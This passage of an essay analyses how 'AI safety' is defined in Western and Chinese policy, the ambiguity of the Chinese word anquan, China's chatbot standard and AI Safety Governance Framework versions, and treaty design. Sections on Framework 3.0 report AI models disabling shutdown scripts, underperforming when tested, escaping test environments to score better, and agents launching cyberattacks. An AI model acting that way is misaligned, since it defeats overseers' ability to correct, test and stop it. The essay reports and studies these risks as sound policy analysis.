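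Müller and Spielkamp make the most direct attack on the claim of neutrality. They grant that almost everyone agrees that human extinction and domination by AI would be bad. But they argue that longtermists create an "illusion of neutrality" when they turn that agreement into a calculation, in which even a 1 percent chance of affecting endless future generations outweighs anything that affects only the present. Dignity and justice have no obvious numerical value, so they are outweighed without anyone having argued that they matter less. They add that the calculation favours dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against a later threat. Müller and Spielkamp consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as a misaligned AI.

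This is a good objection to using expected value to rank every problem, but it doesn't challenge the shared judgment about extinction. People can also give extinction priority without calculating expected value. A believer in human rights can say that killing eight billion people would violate the right to life eight billion times, without mentioning anyone's descendants. Müller and Spielkamp accept that future people matter and object only to the framework longtermists have built around that idea.

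A broader meaning of "safety" might not satisfy the critics either. At the time of the 2023 British summit, Kamala Harris defined AI safety as covering the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, thought even this would narrow the debate. He cites the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of the Truman administration, which promised Black Americans a right to safety from "lawless violence". This implied that lawful violence was acceptable, and reformers ended up improving police procedure while the prisons grew. Chen fears that "safe AI" will likewise leave activists checking audits instead of asking the question they wanted to ask, whether companies should be gathering the data at all. The parallel is only suggestive, but it identifies a commitment in both broad and narrow definitions, which assume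 that people will go on building the systems and need only make them safe.

### From safety to security

Defenders of a narrow definition had a practical argument. In 2024 Anthony Aguirre, who ran the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti that people should name their particular worry, such as deepfakes, and stop calling everything safety. Albergotti compared the broad usage to asking America's workplace safety inspectors to also handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. He warned that mixing bioweapons with arguments about diversity would expose the work on bioweapons to "toxic political discourse".

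Both governments renamed their institutes within a year and a half. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, the government emphasised weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, added a team to study criminal misuse with the interior ministry, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This exclusion probably removed little from the institute's work, since Nelson had complained from the start that it was confined to technical problems in advanced systems. The institute continued its research on keeping control of AI, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which Müller and Spielkamp describe as aiming to ensure that AI systems operate "according to our goals".

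The American institute changed more. According to Albergotti, its original mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy to workforce skills. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its stated priorities no longer included privacy or jobs. The department also gave it the new tasks of assessing foreign AI systems, looking for hidden foreign influence in them, and resisting foreign regulation that would burden American companies.

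Albergotti's warning looks fairly good in hindsight. The American institute had the broader mandate and lost more of it, and the subjects that survived in both countries were mostly those that people had called non-political. But the British institute was also renamed, despite its narrow mandate. Two institutes are also limited evidence, and the change of president in the United States may account for some of the difference.

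The new names did not take politics out of the work. A chemist can test whether a model helps with nerve gas without taking a political position, but anyone looking for "malign foreign influence" has to decide which influence is malign. When the American centre evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, it also measured how often they repeated Communist Party narratives that it judged inaccurate or misleading. Some of those judgments may be simple matters of fact, but if an American complained that *anquan* covers political content, a Chinese official could point to this test.

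Wang noticed a related problem before either institute changed its name. American limits on chip exports are mostly about competing with China, Wang argued, but they start to look like safety measures once people fear what China might do with advanced AI. The competition may itself make a catastrophe more likely, and calling all of it safety hides that trade-off. Narrowing the definition to catastrophes doesn't prevent this, because a government can use the fear of a catastrophe to justify policies it wanted anyway.

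### Permanent authoritarian rule as a catastrophe

The political commitment that a one-party state would notice first is the inclusion of authoritarian rule in lists of catastrophes. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included a repressive totalitarian world government, and Greaves uses a permanent dictatorship as a standard case. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that counts permanent political disempowerment, resulting from undermined democratic processes, among the catastrophes AI could cause. According to Müller and Spielkamp, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought put "AI-enabled autocracies" on a list of grand challenges alongside new weapons of mass destruction.

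Western laws are less consistent. Europe's Code of Practice tells companies to consider risks to democratic processes and the concentration of power, while California's definition of catastrophic risk mentions neither. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, also omitted both from its one-sentence statement, published the same year as his longer list. Nobody knows whether the Chinese scholars who signed that statement would have signed the longer list.

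Whether Borland could accept such an entry depends on the wording. The table shows how four versions apply to Borland and to the imaginary council of twelve with its obedient AI.

| Entry in the list | Would Borland sign? | Does it cover the council? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent authoritarian rule | Only if it denied being authoritarian | Yes, if nobody can remove the council |
| One state or company permanently ruling the world | Yes | No, because the council rules one country |
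| Using AI to seize power in breach of a country's constitution | Probably | Only if the takeover broke the constitution |
| People permanently losing the ability to replace their government | No | Yes, if the loss is permanent |

Borland has good reason to sign the second version, since it doesn't want a foreign government or an American company to rule it for ever. Arden and Corvia, its neighbours in the earlier example, could sign too, each with a different would-be ruler in mind. The third version would appeal to any leader who is afraid of his generals. It would also protect Borland's existing arrangements, because the constitution reserves power for the party. The fourth is closest to what most Western authors fear, and Borland would reject it because it describes Borland's government, or what that government hopes to become.

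Leaving the entry out would get Borland's signature, and a treaty can address one danger and leave others to separate treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a respectable precedent. It had no clause about elections, and no reasonable person took that omission as American approval of one-party rule.

Leaving permanent authoritarian rule off the list of catastrophes may still favour Borland once the parties start choosing measures. Suppose they consider requiring every government to record what its citizens ask powerful AI models. With invented figures, this measure would cut the chance of a worldwide engineered plague from 2 percent to 1 percent and raise the chance that Borland's party rules permanently from 10 percent to 20 percent. If the list contains only plagues, wars and runaway machines, the parties would count the first change and ignore the second. If it also includes permanent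 authoritarian rule, they have to weigh the two changes against each other. Arden might still decide that the measure was worth it, but the shorter list would not require its officials to consider the question.

A list without the entry is therefore neutral in its wording, and possibly in its intent, but not in its effects. Adding the entry wouldn't make the list neutral, because Borland could fairly say that it had come to discuss plagues and that the other governments were asking it to condemn itself.

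Drafters could leave authoritarian rule out of the treaty and address the disagreement through limits on what governments may do about the dangers it lists. Inspectors could count chips and test shutdown switches but could not collect citizens' messages or names. Borland could then sign without condemning itself, and the treaty would give its police no new information. Borland could still record its citizens' messages under its own laws, and Corvia would have to decide whether to accept that in return for the inspections.

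The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which combined security with human rights. It wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders and apparently expected the human rights provisions to cause it little trouble. Soviet dissidents then formed groups to monitor whether their government complied, and the government arrested many of them. Leaders of a one-party state today who remember this may read an AI treaty's clauses on democracy more carefully than Soviet leaders read the human rights provisions.

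## The Chinese word anquan and its translation

The Chinese text of an AI treaty between the United States and China would normally use the same word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". An American delegation could sign a clause on AI safety with engineered pandemics and AI systems that nobody can switch off in mind. Chinese officials could later apply the clause to a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party. The two governments would have agreed on the wording, but not on its application, which is neutrality in sense (d).

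### Ordinary and official meanings

In everyday Chinese, *anquan* has little to do with politics. According to Nyman's *Towards a global security studies* (2023), people often use it to talk about crime or factory safety standards. Some writers also translate it as "stable". But Chinese has a separate word for stability, *wending* (稳定), and officials often use the two together. A May 2025 government white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era* (Foreign Languages Press, 2025), warns that AI and other new technologies will affect "national security and social stability". The Chinese version uses *anquan* for "security" and *wending* for "stability".

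*Anquan* has been a political term for a fairly short time. Nyman studied 140 speeches, laws and policy documents from 1926 to 2022. When the early texts use *anquan*, it typically means safety at work. Mao Zedong wrote constantly about dangers to the revolution, but he called them imperialism, feudalism and counter-revolution. The first explicit reference to national security that Nyman found is from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping argued that the country could not be secure without economic development.

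After the Tiananmen protests of 1989, China's leaders talked at home about stability, which Deng said "overrides everything", and used it to justify the crackdown. Abroad, President Jiang Zemin promoted a "new security concept" of cooperation between states. Officials gradually combined the two ideas during the 1990s. The SARS epidemic and the American war on terror then gave them reasons to add disease, terrorism and separatism to the list of threats.

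### Political security in the official doctrine

Xi Jinping announced China's current security doctrine on 15 April 2014. Its official English name is the "holistic approach to national security", though Nyman prefers "total national security". The doctrine first covered eleven kinds of security, including cyber, cultural and environmental security, and had grown to sixteen by the time Nyman wrote. These do not all rank equally, since Article 3 of the *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), as published by DigiChina, makes the security of the people the purpose of national security work and political security its foundation. Article 4 puts the Communist Party in charge.

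The 2025 white paper repeats this formula. Its official English version describes national security as "centered on the safety of the people, grounded in political security", translating *anquan* as two English words in one sentence. China Daily (2025) and the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* both use "the people's security" instead. Readers of the official English might think that the government wants safety for the people and security for the Party, although in Chinese it promises *anquan* to both.

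Political security means keeping the Party in power. The white paper states that Party leadership and the socialist system must "remain intact". Nyman sees this as a basic difference from Western theories of security, which separate the state from the government running it. In China the party-state is what must be protected, so citizens who oppose the Party count as a threat to national security. Decoding China's *Security*, a dictionary entry on the official term, adds that in Party rhetoric everyone's personal security depends on the regime's. An official who accepts this can sincerely believe that censorship keeps people safe.

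### Reading anquan in AI policy

The doctrine doesn't determine what *anquan* means in every document about AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes "safety/security" when he can't tell which is meant. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) also shows how much context can help settle the meaning. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which Party leaders set economic and social policy for several years, called for oversight systems to ensure AI *anquan*. The official English translation uses "safety".

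Sheehan noted that the phrase appeared in a part of the document on public security, which also covered disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological risks. AI-generated content was discussed in a different section. He concluded that the leaders were thinking of large-scale threats to the public, not chatbots that express unapproved opinions. Later commentaries were less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology" for large models.

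Context can also favor translating *anquan* as "security". For years senior Chinese leaders had said that AI must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, though English-speaking researchers could take the phrase as a concern about humans losing control of AI. The Chinese word for "controllable" therefore leaves open who should have control, as the English word does.

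The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more sceptical, and urges caution about the view of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Its example of "imagined convergence" is a pledge on AI *anquan* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024 and released in Chinese and English. Jeff Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, told Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) that policy and industry papers sometimes leave the meaning of *anquan* unclear. He also thinks that work on one kind of *anquan* can help with the other. For example, China's register of algorithms might later help officials regulate much more capable systems.

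*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so translators into English have to choose. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security" in a passage about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, material most English speakers would associate with AI safety. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used both in translating the title of a draft standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The full title has "Cybersecurity" in its first half and "Safety" in its second, though CSET notes that the draft is mainly about content the Party finds objectionable.

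Even word order can change in translation. In February 2025 China launched its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), but its Chinese name puts development before *anquan*. That order fits a Party saying, quoted by Sheehan, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

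### A proposal for a second word

Engineers have a different complaint, that *anquan* makes accidents hard to distinguish from attacks. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All Anquan Is the Same"), separates safety from security with a rule of thumb from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in critical systems. Safety concerns harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns harm the surroundings may do to the system. A car with faulty brakes is a safety problem, while a thief who hacks its locks is a security problem.

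Engineers developed separate international standards for safety and security, and Chinese standards bodies translated both words as *anquan*. "Functional safety", which concerns dangerous failures in electronic systems, became *gongneng anquan*. "Information security" became *xinxi anquan*, and "cybersecurity" became *wangluo anquan*. These compounds are usually clear, though three Chinese vehicle standards have *xinxi anquan* in their Chinese titles and "cybersecurity" in their English ones. The general terms are more ambiguous. For instance, "system *anquan*" can mean system safety or system security.

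Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, proposes to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security, or *anbaoxing* (安保性) for security as a property. Chinese speakers already use *anbao* for guarding people and buildings, and for security treaties between states. Zhao also considered *anfang*, but it makes people think of burglar alarms and surveillance cameras. Laws and standards would keep their official names, and authors would add the new term in a note.

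Zhao considers the strongest objection to be that nobody can change such established usage. Zhao replies that new papers, textbooks and courses can start using the word, and that it will disappear if it doesn't help. Another objection is that safety and security are intertwined. Zhao answers that causes, symptoms and treatments are intertwined in medicine too, and doctors still need a word for each.

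For AI, the distinction between safety and security matters most when a developer has to convince a reviewer that a system is safe. Suppose the maker of a self-driving car argues that it has dealt with every hazard it identified. An attacker then gets past the check on wireless software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives the road. This is a security threat, but it invalidates the safety argument. Zhao fears that if the paperwork uses *anquan* for both the hazards and the attack, reviewers may check only whether the list of hazards is complete, without asking for an analysis of possible attackers. That is plausible, but Zhao gives no real case of it and accepts that Chinese researchers know the difference.

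A second word would also do little to keep political content out of AI safety. By the rule of thumb, a chatbot that spreads banned opinions is a system harming its surroundings, so a censor could still call it a safety problem. The censor could also call it a matter of *anbao*, since Zhao includes "social order" among the things that security engineers protect. Loss of control, which English speakers call an AI safety problem mostly out of habit, also fits the scheme badly. Zhao's safety engineers study failures and hazards, not intelligent opponents, but an AI that resists shutdown would be both a hazard and an opponent.

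### Counting the words around anquan

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used statistics to study what official texts associate with safety. They collected AI policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, an American executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They then moved a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. Their measure of association between two terms, x and y, is

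NPMI = log[P(x,y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log P(x,y)

where P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both. The score is 0 if the terms meet as often as chance predicts, and 1 if neither ever appears without the other.

The published figures imply about 6,200 Chinese windows, of which 2,294, or 37 percent, contain *anquan*. The Chinese word for "stability" appears in 135 windows, so chance alone would put *anquan* in about 50 of them. *Anquan* appears in 128, which gives "stability" a score of 0.24, the highest of any term in the Chinese texts. The term closest to "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.52) and "robustness" in the American ones (0.38). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name, and that *anquan* in China is "operationally synonymous with the maintenance of social order".

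The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. One mention of a word falls into about 15 successive windows, so the 135 windows for "stability" come from only about nine mentions. "Robustness" appears in 15 American windows, probably from a single mention. The European result is stronger, with 975 windows for "health". But even a strong association wouldn't make two words synonyms. English speakers often say "health and safety" because they mean different things by the two words.

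Guo and Zhang also measured how well connected each term was, and call *anquan* a "super-node" that joins technical terms to political ones. It has the most links in the Chinese network, to 14 of the 49 other terms. "Safety" also has 14 links in both the European and American networks, but four terms have more in the European network and six have more in the American one. A better test of whether a term is a bridge is how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. On that measure, *anquan* scores 0.05, far below "algorithm" (0.29) and "R&D" (0.30).

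The method could not have shown whether Chinese officials confuse safety with security, because it counted "safety" and "security" separately in English but counted every *anquan* as one term. Somebody has to read the passage to find out which meaning its author intended, as Sheehan did with the plenum decision. Guo and Zhang themselves warn that policy texts may differ from what officials do in practice.

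### Whether the word causes the blending

If every Chinese official adopted *anbao*, the country's internet regulator would have to decide what to call its check for politically sensitive content, but it would still make companies run that check on their algorithms, as it did in the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes that Sheehan describes.

The history that Nyman traces also suggests that the word isn't the main cause. Under Mao, the Party was already determined to stay in power and the word *anquan* was available, but its leaders described their enemies in other terms. The Party adopted the vocabulary of security decades later. The 2015 law names political security separately from the security of the people, and from economic, military, cultural and social security. Its drafters didn't confuse threats to the Party with physical hazards such as faulty boilers, but chose to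 cover both in one policy.

German and Spanish also each have one word, *Sicherheit* and *seguridad*, that covers both safety and security. The German and Spanish texts of the EU's AI Act are as valid as the English one, and applying them doesn't give officials a duty to keep the ruling party in office. The British and American governments moved their AI safety institutes towards security work even though English has two words, but having two words made those changes easier to notice.

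The language still matters. With *anquan*, an author can leave open which danger a document is about without seeming evasive, and two signatories can each assume the meaning they prefer. Someone who reads only the English version may never learn that the translator had to choose between meanings. I therefore think the word causes much of the misunderstanding abroad and some of the trouble that Zhao's engineers have with their paperwork. But the Party's doctrine and the regulator's duties explain much better than the word does why political content counts as an AI risk in China.

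If that is right, treaty drafters can't solve the problem by finding a better translation. They could avoid using the word on its own and name particular dangers, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or copies itself to escape shutdown. Chinese negotiators might find support for this in the white paper, which opposes "overstretching the concept of national security". That passage is presumably a response to American trade restrictions, but an American delegation could also quote it against the Chinese side.

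## What Chinese AI safety rules cover, from political content to loss of control

Chinese regulators have listed many specific dangers, from chatbots that offend the Party to AI systems that copy themselves and seek power. Their main standard for chatbots treats political stability as a matter of safety. The official guidance on AI risks in general is harder to judge, because it lists political concerns alongside dangers that would worry any government.

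### The standard for chatbots

The rule with the most practical force is GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard for generative AI services. Regulators issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year, according to the English translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard is formally voluntary, since a catalogue entry classes it as "recommended", but a company cannot legally launch a model without filing the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The China Media Project reports that the model also has to pass the CAC's standards.

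Developers must guard against 31 main risks. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", the Party's official set of public virtues. These violations include undermining national unity and social stability, promoting terrorism and extremism, and endangering national security. Other risks on the list would be familiar to EU regulators. In an introduction to an earlier draft, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* identifies algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as widely recognised risks. It describes the guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history as specific to the censored Chinese internet.

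Each developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The questions must cover every kind of output the service produces, in every language it supports. Developers must also filter their training data and follow set methods for labelling it.

An organisation with a key role in drafting the standard helped write sample questions, which went on sale as a supplement. In his analysis for the China Media Project, Alex Colville found that the questions test whether a model knows what the Party considers dangerous. In them, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, democratization in Taiwan counts as undermining national unity, and academic research or a public artwork can count as terrorism and extremism. The samples aren't part of the standard, so a company could write milder questions, but one that wants approval has little reason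 to depart from what the drafters had in mind.

Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 recommended none and replied that the Chinese government was working hard to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. In response to a sample question about Taiwan, Zhipu's model denied that any "democratization process" existed there.

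Colville reports only a very small test, with one question put to three models, a second answer from one of them, no repeated trials and no Western models for comparison. The test took place before the standard took effect, so it can't show what the standard changed, but it does illustrate the kind of answer that the sample questions reward. Colville reached DeepSeek's model through an outside provider, which suggests that the evasion came from the model and not from a filter on a Chinese website.

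Ten of the 17 companies that signed the AI safety pledge of December 2024 contributed to the standard. Colville concludes that the standard probably reflects what the pledge means by safety. That is possible, but a company has good reason to help write any rule it will have to follow, whether or not it shares the rule's idea of safety. A company could screen out banned opinions because the regulator requires it, and test whether its models help people make bioweapons because its engineers are worried.

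### Three versions of the framework

The broader guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework. The standards committee TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, during China's national cybersecurity week and under the CAC's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first version a governance "toolbox" rather than a new hard law.

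TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covered loss of control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the committee could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In version 2.0, published in 2025, the committee wrote that AI might do this after a sudden leap in intelligence, and added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked this principle to human survival.

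Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes how it grew. The committee added the danger that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive data on these subjects out of training. It recommended "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and wanted humans to make the final decision at critical stages. It also discussed falling demand for labour and people's emotional dependence on AI. Political content, listed as "information content risks", remained a central concern.

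TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. The committee drafted it with research institutes, companies and one of the CAC's own technical centres, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released"). By then the committee could point to reports that some AI models had rewritten or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. Others had reportedly noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or had broken out of a test environment into real computer systems to get a better score. The committee also describes AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, deciding to launch a cyberattack in pursuit of a legitimate goal.

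In the preface, the committee says AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. Its governance principles call for keeping AI under human control at all times and actively studying consensus norms on catastrophic AI risks. The call to study norms doesn't commit anyone to adopting them, and the same sentence makes promoting AI innovation the first priority. Still, a Chinese standards committee and a Western safety researcher could agree on much about shutdown scripts.

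They would disagree sooner about other parts of version 3.0. One principle requires prompt measures against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. The committee doesn't rank these four. Since Chinese law makes political security the foundation of national security, a threat to the Party's rule can appear in the same list as a threat to the human species. In a commentary on version 2.0, the Shanghai researcher Wang Yingchun similarly wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily.

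The phrase "illegal information" also brings in politics. The committee worries that attackers will trick models into producing such information, and that bad training data will have the same effect. The phrase could cover both a recipe for nerve gas and an opinion that Chinese law prohibits, and this part of the framework alone doesn't make clear how much of the work is censorship.

The committee also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk. Under "supply chain", it accuses certain countries of using technological monopolies and export controls to maliciously cut off the global AI supply chain, which could leave developers without chips, software or services. A hospital that can't get replacement chips for its diagnostic system has a safety problem, but no American delegation could accept the entry as written, because it would be admitting to malice. The entry is also in tension with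 China's complaint that other countries stretch the concept of national security too far, which Xi Jinping had repeated at a conference in Shanghai two months earlier, according to Xinhua.

The framework is voluntary, but companies have reasons to follow it. In a state television interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!"), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Wen added that following it could also win customers' trust.

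### The security minister's list

On 13 September 2026, the day before version 3.0 appeared, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI in the magazine *China Cyberspace*. The financial news site JRJ carried a Chinese summary of the six risks in the essay:

- Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which threatens political security, the political system and ideology.
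- AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and faster. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users leak data by putting it into foreign products.
- Countries with a lead in AI restrict others' access to technology in the name of national security.
- Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility strain social governance.
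- AI changes warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) singled out the threat to the political regime. Cowhig (2026), who translated the essay into English, also highlighted the danger that cheap, persuasive AI-generated writing could pose to the Party's leadership. None of Chen's six headings is about AI escaping human control, though the closest is probably the fully automated cyberattack.

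The essay shows that a senior official puts political security first when he writes about AI for a Chinese audience. It is weaker evidence of the whole government's priorities. Chen's ministry catches spies, so he would probably list espionage and hostile propaganda even if other officials were mainly worried about rogue AI. An American counterintelligence chief's list might not mention loss of control either, but it would be odd for it to begin with the survival of the governing party.

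### Convergence or political control

Western researchers who read the Chinese documents disagree about how far the two countries' concerns are converging. Singer pointed to the companies' 2024 pledge as evidence of a "surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries. Colville accepts that the two sides should discuss catastrophic risks, but thinks China's first priority is political control and that this limits what Chinese companies and scientists can do. Colville also argues that some of what China calls safety is dangerous by the standards of freer societies. Some Western lists of AI catastrophes include authoritarian governments using AI to shape public opinion, so a rule that Chinese regulators regard as protective could help cause one of those catastrophes.

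Sheehan and Singer's view explains why the framework changed. A government that cared only about censorship would have little reason to write about models that disable their own shutdown scripts, or to propose removing missile data from training sets. The Chinese legal scholar Hong Yanqing considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer also think the framework is mainly for Chinese regulators and developers, which makes it less likely to be diplomatic show. They note that the committee released version 2.0 at a domestic event, a week before a UN meeting where China presented a different initiative. Version 3.0 also came out at the domestic event, but it seems to be meant for foreign readers too, since it includes an English text and promotes the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization.

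Colville's view better explains which rules companies have to follow. The standard puts core socialist values first, and a model needs approval before it can launch legally. The detailed passages on rogue AI, by contrast, are in guidance. Sheehan and Singer agree that control of politically sensitive content has mainly driven China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change. They also find that China gives more weight to development than to risk, in both words and practice. So they disagree with Colville less than "convergence" suggests. Both sides could accept that censorship comes first today and still disagree about how much the newer concerns will matter.

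The timing helps explain some of the disagreement, because Colville wrote in the summer of 2025, before version 2.0 came out. Since then, the concern with loss of control has moved some way towards ordinary regulation. In May 2026, according to The Straits Times, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents that name "operational loss of control" as a risk and require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. That fits Sheehan and Singer's prediction that China would turn the framework into rules quickly. However, the first standards to take effect after version 1.0 included rules on labelling AI-generated content, which would also be useful to censors.

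The two concerns can also have the same source. Sheehan and Singer describe the Party's fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". Borland, the imaginary one-party state, supported a shutdown rule for this reason. If China has the same motive, its fear of rogue AI is sincere, and Colville is also right that political control comes first.

Regulators' decisions on models that pass one test and fail another would be better evidence. If the CAC refused to register a model that answered every question about Taiwan correctly but resisted shutdown, Colville's view would be less convincing. If it registered that model and rejected one that was easy to shut down but recommended Uyghur exchange programmes, Sheehan and Singer's view would seem too optimistic.

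### Removing the political entries

A treaty drafter could cross out every political entry in the Chinese documents and see whether the provisions on weapons and loss of control still make sense. If they do, the two governments could agree on those provisions and leave the rest to Chinese law. The drafter may not need to know which of these concerns Chinese leaders care about more.

For the chatbot standard, the result is disappointing. Without the political entries, the familiar risks that CSET picks out are bias, privacy and copyright. They are worth regulating, but none of them is a catastrophe. The framework does much better:

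| Provision | Where it appears | What happens without the political entries |
|---|---|---|
| Keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons out of training | Version 2.0 | Nothing changes |
| Circuit breakers and one-click control | Version 2.0 | Nothing changes |
| Models that disable shutdown scripts, deceive testers or break into outside systems | Version 3.0 | Nothing changes |
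| Attacks that make a model produce illegal information | Version 3.0 | The entry covers weapons recipes and fraud, but no longer covers banned opinions |
| Promoting terrorism and extremism | Chatbot standard | Somebody has to rewrite the entry |
| Foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk | Version 3.0 | The entry goes, or becomes a general warning about shortages |

The committee's document covers political content as well as weapons and loss of control, but neither kind of provision depends on the other for its meaning. An engineer can check whether a model disables its shutdown script without knowing the Party's position on Taiwan, and the entries on political content would still make sense without those on weapons. Similarly, deleting democratic processes from the European Code of Practice would leave its requirements on weapons intact.

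"Terrorism and extremism" is harder to separate. Most governments want chatbots to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, but under the sample questions, scholarship and art can also count as terrorism. Deleting the entry to end the censorship would also remove the protection against attacks. A drafter would have to replace the label with a description of what the model must not do, such as explain how to build a bomb. The weapons provision in version 2.0 already comes close to this. It mentions terrorists as a reason for concern, but its countermeasure removes the dangerous data no matter who might ask for it.

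Somebody also has to decide which entries are political. A fake video of a president announcing a missile attack could start a war, so any government might regard it as a safety risk. A fake video of a party leader taking a bribe is harder to classify, and a genuine video of the bribe should not count as a safety risk. Chen's first risk covers "political rumours" and "harmful information" without distinguishing between these cases. The test works well for the dangers furthest from politics but becomes less useful as they get closer to it.

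Regulators might combine two provisions in practice even if they are separate on paper. Suppose a regulator uses a single test of 2,000 questions, 1,900 on political content and 100 on dangerous pathogens, with a pass mark of 95 percent. A model that gives the approved answer to every political question passes with 95 percent even if it answers every pathogen question unsafely. A model that handles every pathogen question safely but gets 101 political questions wrong scores 94.95 percent and fails. Separate pass marks for the two topics would solve this, and a treaty could require them without asking China to drop its political questions.

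China's system for checking models could make it practical to separate the tests for weapons and shutdown from those for political content. Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a combination of company self-assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What Framework 3.0 Focuses On"). An outside evaluator could run the weapons and shutdown tests without seeing the political questions. But its Chinese staff and funding might still depend on the officials who write those questions.

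### Who holds the control

The provisions on human control pass the separability test, but the Chinese documents are inconsistent about who the humans are. Version 3.0 uses *renlei* (人类), or humankind. In version 2.0, "humans" keep the final decision at critical stages. The May 2026 guidelines are more specific and give users the final decision over what an agent does on its own initiative.

"Loss of control" has no settled definition in Chinese or English. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, found no definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing, so it drew two meanings from ordinary usage. A system can fail to work according to set rules or people's wishes, or people can lose the ability to operate and manage it. A chatbot that praises a banned book might count as out of control under the first meaning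 because it has broken a rule, but not under the second, because its provider can still switch it off. A treaty against loss of control should use the second meaning, because under the first, Chinese officials could apply the treaty to dissent without misusing the term.

Suppose a woman in Chengdu tells an AI agent to translate a banned article and send it to her friends. The May guidelines give her the final say over the agent's own decisions, so it must ask her before taking a step she didn't request, such as subscribing to the newspaper. But the content rules require the provider to stop the agent from sending the article, so the agent refuses. Although Version 3.0 lists refusing a user's instructions as one way a model can depart from expected behaviour, Chinese regulators would hardly call this refusal a loss of control, because the agent is doing what they told the provider to make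 it do.

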